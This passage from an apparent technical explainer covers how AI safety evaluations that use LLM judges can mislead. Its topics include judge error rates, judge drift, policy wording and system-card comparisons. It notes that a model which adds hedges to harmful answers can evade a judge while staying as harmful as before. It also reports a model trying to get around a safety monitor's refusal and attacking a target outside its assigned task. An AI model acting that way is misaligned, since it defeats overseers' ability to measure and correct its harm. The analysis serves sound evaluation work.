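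Even if a gate flagged some conversations, the correction would depend heavily on its error rates. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate from 29% to 56%, depending on the sensitivity and specificity they assume. They describe the calculation as illustrative because they never measured specificity.

PPI++ still works when the judge flags nothing, but only because the estimate then doesn't depend on the judge. Both of the judge's rates are zero, so the adjustment is zero and the estimate equals the rate from the human labels in the sample.

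### How many labels a fair comparison needs

The safest design is to give both models the same requests and have people label a random sample of each model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. The cost depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect and on how good the judge is. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human label and $0.01 or less for a judge's label.

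Suppose the true rates are 5% and 10%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the table, suppose also that the judge labels enough answers from each model to make its own sampling noise negligible.

| Method | Human labels per model | Labeling cost for both models |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 430 | $4,300 |
| PPI++, sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98 | 180 | $1,800 |
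| PPI++, sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.90 | 365 | $3,650 |

Having the judge label 10,000 answers from each model would add up to $200. The good judge would still cut the total cost by more than half, while the weaker one would save only about 10%.

A judge sometimes saves less labeling when people label both models' answers to the same requests. Li found that adding a judge to 80 such pairs narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as labeling 10% more pairs would. The pairs came from two versions of an agent that mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so there were few differences for the judge to help predict.

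The Rogan-Gladen correction can need more labels. In an example by Lee and colleagues, where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and a reported rate of 30%, it takes about 200 calibration labels to get a single model's 95% interval below 10 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that the interval widens as J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) shrinks, so a weaker judge needs more labels.

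Certifying that a model is safe enough also takes many labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt the Rogan-Gladen approach to test whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit, and try it on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety. They set a stricter pass mark when the judge's error rates are uncertain. Suppose the limit is 5%, the example judge labels 10,000 answers, and the calibration set has 50 harmful and 150 harmless answers. The model would pass only if the judge reported a failure rate below about 4.0%, compared with 5.5% if the judge's error rates were known exactly. To have an even chance of passing, the model would need a true harm rate of about 2.6%, compared with 4.5% if the error rates were known exactly.

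Sharing a calibration set between two models is meant to save money, but researchers need labels from both models to check whether sharing is safe. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates, when the rates are around 20% to 30%, takes about 292 harmless responses per condition. For safe models, the check must detect smaller differences. If the judge's specificity were 0.98 on one model and 0.96 on the other, a shared correction would be wrong by about 2.4 points, half the gap in the example above. Reliably detecting that difference in specificity would take about 1,140 harmless answers from each model, more than six times the 180 labels per model that PPI++ needs to compare the models directly.

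## Before-and-after comparisons when the judge or the model's style changes

Developers often test a model before and after safety training to see whether the training worked. The judge may have different error rates on the two versions, just as it may on two different models. Because the tests can be months apart, the judge itself may also change between them.

### A new judge can hide an improvement

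Suppose safety training cuts a model's true rate of harmful answers from 10% to 6%, and the developer replaces the judge between the two tests. The old judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and the new one has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

The old judge reported 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 9.8%, for the old version. The new judge reports 0.90 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94, or 10.1%, for the new version. The new version gives 40% fewer harmful answers, but its score is slightly worse.

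The table shows what each judge would report for each version.

| | Old version (true rate 10%) | New version (true rate 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| New judge | 13.5% | 10.1% |

Scoring both versions with the same judge would have shown most of the improvement, a fall of 3.1 points with the old judge or 3.4 points with the new one. But the new judge scores the old version 3.7 points higher than the old judge does, which is enough to hide the improvement when a different judge scores each version.

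The new judge is arguably better, with a Youden's J of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the old judge, so a developer could cause this problem by upgrading the judge in good faith. Switching in the other direction would have exaggerated the improvement by halving the score, from 13.5% to 6.7%.

### A change of style can look like an improvement

Now suppose the developer keeps the old judge and the training doesn't reduce harm, so people still label 10% of the answers harmful. The harmful answers now contain more warnings and qualifications, however, and the judge catches only half of those answers. If specificity stays at 0.98, the reported rate falls from 9.8% to 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 6.8%.

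The same judge would give almost exactly this score if the true rate had fallen to 6%, so the developer can't tell the two cases apart from the scores. Correcting the new score with the judge's error rates on the old version wouldn't help, since the corrected estimate would be about 6.2% and would seem to confirm the improvement.

A 30-point drop in sensitivity is large, but not much larger than the 24-point drop in the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity when Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful answers as stories. The risk of such a drop is probably higher if the judge also helps choose the training data, as GPT-4o-mini did in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

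### Using frozen answers to detect a changed judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect judge drift in products whose answers a judge scores continuously. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of answers, called anchors. The current judge rescores these anchors at regular intervals. Because the answers and their human labels never change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

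The judge's scores also vary by chance, so Li uses a betting procedure to decide when the gap has really changed. The procedure starts with a stake of 1 and bets, at each rescoring, that the judge has become harsher:

new stake = old stake × [1 + bet × (starting gap − current gap)]

The starting gap is the average difference between the judge's scores and the human labels before monitoring began. If the judge hasn't changed, the bet is fair and the stake stays at 1 on average. The chance that a fair bet ever multiplies the stake by 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting continues. On one dataset, Li runs ten of these bets, one in each direction (harsher and more lenient) for each of five rating scales. The alarm sounds when any stake reaches 100, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

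A separate monitor tracks the quality scores of the product's new answers and raises an alarm if they fall. Li's rule uses both alarms to determine what changed.

| Quality alarm | Anchor alarm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing changed |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | Earlier, or within a set waiting period | The judge changed |
| Yes | None by the end of the waiting period | The product changed |

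### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on rated chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and rated summaries from the TL;DR dataset. The ratings concern qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, so the results give little evidence of how well the method would work on harm labels. Each run was a stream of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300.

In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most scales (by at most 0.07, where scores run from 0 to 1). The table shows how many of 60 runs detected the switch.

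| Anchors | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50, one rescored every 20 answers | 4 | 4 |
| 150, one rescored every 8 answers | 37 | 23 |
| 200, one rescored every 5 answers | 60 | 50 |

With the largest anchor set, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, but it took a median of 498 answers. In a comparison with other detection methods, Li gives a detection rate of 97% for the same switch, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the switch.

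This switch couldn't show whether the rule would wrongly attribute a drop in scores to the product, because the new judge was more lenient and the quality monitor only responds to falling scores. Li therefore ran a harder test by telling the original judge to grade more strictly, for example to "reserve 4 for flawless work". Scores for chatbot answers fell by up to 0.15, which could easily look like a decline in the product.

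On chatbot answers, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 answers, and in 91 with a waiting period of 50. On summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores by up to 0.23, the rule was right in all 120 runs with the longer waiting period.

In half of those runs, though, the product had also become worse, and the rule still counts as correct if it identifies a change in the judge. Li designed it this way because a quality alarm is unreliable once the judge has changed. In safety testing, finding that the judge has changed should therefore prompt a new check of the model, which may also have become worse.

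With too few anchors, the rule can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product, which can be worse than missing a warning. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25. With 50 anchors, the rule attributed the drop to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, because the quality alarm went off long before the anchors showed a problem.

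Li also tried a simpler method, described as the industry default, which compares recent anchor scores with the starting gap and repeats a statistical test at the 5% level after every new score. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers and 67% of the runs on summaries. Each run had about 240 anchor scores and, as with repeated attacks, each repeat of the test added another chance of a false alarm.

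### Adapting anchors to safety labels

A company that compares two releases can have the old and new judges score the whole anchor set once and count the labels that differ, without monitoring continuously.

A before-and-after comparison should count harmful and harmless anchors separately. Li's method tracks the judge's average gap from the human labels, and two changes in a safety judge can cancel out in that average. Suppose there are 100 harmful anchors and 100 harmless ones, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.74 while its specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.92. The judge flagged 80 + 2 = 82 anchors before the change and flags 74 + 8 = 82 after it, so the average gap stays the same. But if 10% of a model's responses are harmful, the reported rate would rise from 9.8% to 14.6%.

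The anchors also need to cover the topics in the safety test. Li pools them across topics and acknowledges that this makes the method less likely to detect a change that affects only one topic. For example, an update might make a safety judge more lenient about medical advice but not about weapons.

### Why frozen anchors can't reveal a change of style

Anchors would not have helped in the hedging example, where the judge stayed the same but the model began to qualify its harmful answers. The judge would flag 80 of the 100 harmful anchors both before and after training, because the anchors had not changed either. Its sensitivity fell only on the new answers, which are not in the anchor set.

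Li proves that changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a shift in their scores indicates a change in the judge. For the same reason, the anchors contain no information about how well the judge handles a new style.

Li's quality monitor probably wouldn't trigger an alert either, because it checks for declines and a lower reported rate would count as an improvement. A monitor that checked for changes in either direction would trigger an alert, which under the rule would mean that the product had changed. That would be true, but the developer might well take it as evidence that the model had become safer.

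To detect the problem, people have to label some of the new version's answers. The developer would need about 40 harmful answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.50. If 10% of answers are harmful, that means labeling about 400 random answers from each version.

### Small changes to a judge's instructions

A judge can change even if its underlying model stays the same, because its prompt and policy also affect its verdicts. Zhang tested twelve prompts, some of which differed only in wording. Two of these gave DeepSeek V3 reported rates of 13.3% and 33.3%. Switching from the first prompt to the second between tests could hide an improvement of up to 20 points.

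Prompt wording had a much smaller effect for most kinds of harm. Across the twelve prompts, the reported rate varied by 39.6 points on requests about copyright but by at most 5.4 points in any other category. A quarter of the requests concerned copyright, so that category could account for about 10 points of variation in the overall rate, and the others together for less than 3. Prompt wording would probably matter much less in a test limited to subjects such as weapons and cybercrime.

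In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges decide whether AI agents had acted safely, and changed only the written safety policy. Some rewrites kept the policy's meaning, as three people confirmed. Others made a strict policy more lenient, for example by replacing "must not" with "should avoid".

The table shows how often each judge's verdicts changed. The two middle columns give the changes beyond those that occurred when the judge received the identical prompt again.

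| Judge | Identical prompt | Same meaning, all rewrites | Same meaning, exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | +1.1 points | +2.7 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.6 points | +6.4 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | +3.5 points | +9.1 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +7.6 points | +6.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

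For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, switching to a lenient policy had at least three times the effect of any rewrite that kept the policy's meaning. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to rewrites that keep the meaning as to ones that change it. Rewrites that keep the meaning still matter when two versions of a model are close, at least with the smaller judges. Moving a policy's exceptions to a separate section at the start changed about 9% of DeepSeek's verdicts.

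GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model tested, was no more likely to change its verdict after an equivalent rewrite than after a rerun. It is still rated "Fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and equivalent policies. But random variation between reruns could explain most of that 31%, since the rewrites caused no extra changes overall.

In a before-and-after comparison, the direction of the changed verdicts matters as much as their number, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the reported rate. The switch to a lenient policy moved almost every changed verdict from unsafe to safe. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 118 of 200 verdicts from unsafe to safe and none from safe to unsafe, so the rate of unsafe behavior it reported fell by 59 percentage points, although the agents' behavior was the same. The fall would be smaller on an ordinary test, because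 the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases in this one.

Adding text to the policy that has nothing to do with its rules can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers, review notes and similar text, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. The highest figure was for GPT-5.4 mini, whose verdicts often change between reruns anyway, so the added text may have caused only some of those changes.

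A judge may also fail to follow a change the developer intended. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested 13 judges with altered definitions of safety, such as one under which sexual content counts as safe. It concludes that when a definition conflicts with the boundaries judges learned in training, they mostly keep to those boundaries. This is compatible with the strong effect of the lenient policy, since judges may adjust how strict they are more readily than what they consider harmful. A company that rewrites its policy can't assume that its judge applies the new definition.

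### More rules, fewer violations

The number of rules in a policy also affects the verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers against one rule at a time, then against a larger set that included that rule. The judges often found that an answer violated the single rule but not the full set, and this inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested.

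In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot said it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this response as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when given all 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave.

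If a company adds rules to its judge's policy between two tests, the model could therefore appear safer without changing. Switching from one long policy to separate checks could make the model appear less safe, partly because 57 checks give the judge 57 chances to raise a false alarm. Some violations that judges find only when checking one rule at a time may be such false alarms, so a disagreement between the two methods doesn't show which verdict is right.

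Liao and colleagues found that asking judges to reason in a set structure didn't reliably fix the problem. Further training and clearer rules both made judges more consistent. But these remedies change the judge, so a developer who adopts one would need to score the old version of the model again with the new judge.

### What AI companies do when their tests change

With a major release, AI companies usually publish a system card or model card that describes the model's safety tests and often compares it with older models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders (its word for judges) and datasets change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare the results directly with scores from earlier cards. For comparison, it lists older models in the same table as the new one.

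This avoids mixing judges if the same grader scored every model in the table. But the figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, which may differ from the versions OpenAI first released and described in earlier cards.

Google DeepMind gives the clearest notice of a changed judge in its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card, dated September 2, 2026 on its *Model cards* page. The company says that it refined its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives, and that it also updates its test questions. It warns that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier Gemini cards.

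The card reports the new model's results as changes from Gemini 3 Flash and says they were calculated with the improved tests. This suggests that Google DeepMind retested the older model, which is the right approach. But the note gives no error rates for the old or new tests, so readers can't work out how much of the difference from earlier cards comes from the judge.

A third example shows how much a revised test can change a score. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and added a note on September 22 that it had "slightly updated" five of its alignment tests. It kept the original scores in the main text and put new scores for GPT-6 Astra and other models in an appendix. The older GPT-5.6 Sol has scores from both versions of two tests.

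| Unwanted behavior by GPT-5.6 Sol | Original test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 7.3% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 59.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the monitor's refusal 5% of the time on the original test and 7.3% of the time on the updated one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the grader, the tasks or something else, and some of the difference could be chance. Comparing models across the two versions would be misleading. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rate on the updated test was 4.3%, which is close to Sol's original rate but 3 percentage points below Sol's rate on the updated test.

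On the same day, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. It replaced the old scores in the table, although it had kept both sets for the alignment tests. Keeping both is more useful to someone who has already quoted the old scores.

Changes in categories can also make earlier and later scores incomparable. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed "violence" to "gore". The merged test has no single earlier score to compare with, but the renamed test is unchanged, so its old scores remain comparable in this respect.

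The same card marks statistically significant differences from the previous model using a McNemar test, which is based on the requests that only one of the two models failed. The test accounts for chance but not for a judge that treats the two models differently. With 1,000 requests, the fall from 9.8% to 6.8% in the hedging example would count as significant, even though the model was as harmful as before.

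In its August update, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. The simulated conversations may be unrepresentative, or the grader may be stricter about the new model's style. Human labels on conversations from both models would help tell these explanations apart.

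### Pinning the judge, rescoring old answers and labeling by hand

A developer can make a before-and-after comparison fairer in three main ways. It can pin the judge (use exactly the same one for both tests), have the new judge rescore the old version's answers, or have people label answers from both versions. The table shows the average change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points, that each method would measure.

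| Method | New judge, true change −4.0 | More hedging, true change 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the original scores | +0.3 | −3.0 |
| Pin the old judge | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| Rescore the old answers with the current judge | −3.4 | −3.0 |
| Label both versions by hand | −4.0 | 0 |

Pinning a judge requires keeping its prompt, policy and settings unchanged, as well as its model. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records the exact model version, how software reads the verdicts, the number of reruns and the date of the check. Publishing the full prompt and policy too would let others repeat the scoring. Some variation would remain, since GPT-5.4 mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of comparisons between identical runs, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

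A company can keep a judge with downloadable weights indefinitely, but a provider may withdraw a commercial one. A pinned judge can also become outdated as language changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tests judges on 194 requests that use slang or refer to events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms to the judges raised their F1 by an average of 0.06. Without such explanations, a pinned judge may gradually miss more harm, and a model's score could improve for that reason alone.

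Rescoring old answers lets a company adopt a better judge and still compare new results with earlier ones. At one cent per label, rescoring 10,000 answers would cost only $100. However, this requires the old answers, and many published benchmarks report only the final rates. If the old model is still available, running it again is a reasonable substitute, although the new answers add some random variation.

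Neither pinning nor rescoring helps if the new version's style changes the judge's error rates. Human labeling avoids this problem but costs much more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 10% to 6% at the 5% significance level, people would have to label about 720 answers from each version. At $5 per label, this would cost $7,200. Combining the human labels with the old judge's verdicts through PPI++ would reduce the number to about 290 per version, or $2,900 in total, if the judge's error rates stayed the same. If its sensitivity had fallen, the estimate would still be valid but less precise.

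A company could keep the same version of its judge for routine tests, rescore old answers whenever it changes the judge, and save hand labeling for important claims that a model has become safer. For those claims, the same people should label answers from both versions of the model during the same period and in mixed order, because human standards can also change over time. Comparing last year's human labels with this year's could create the same error as changing the judge.
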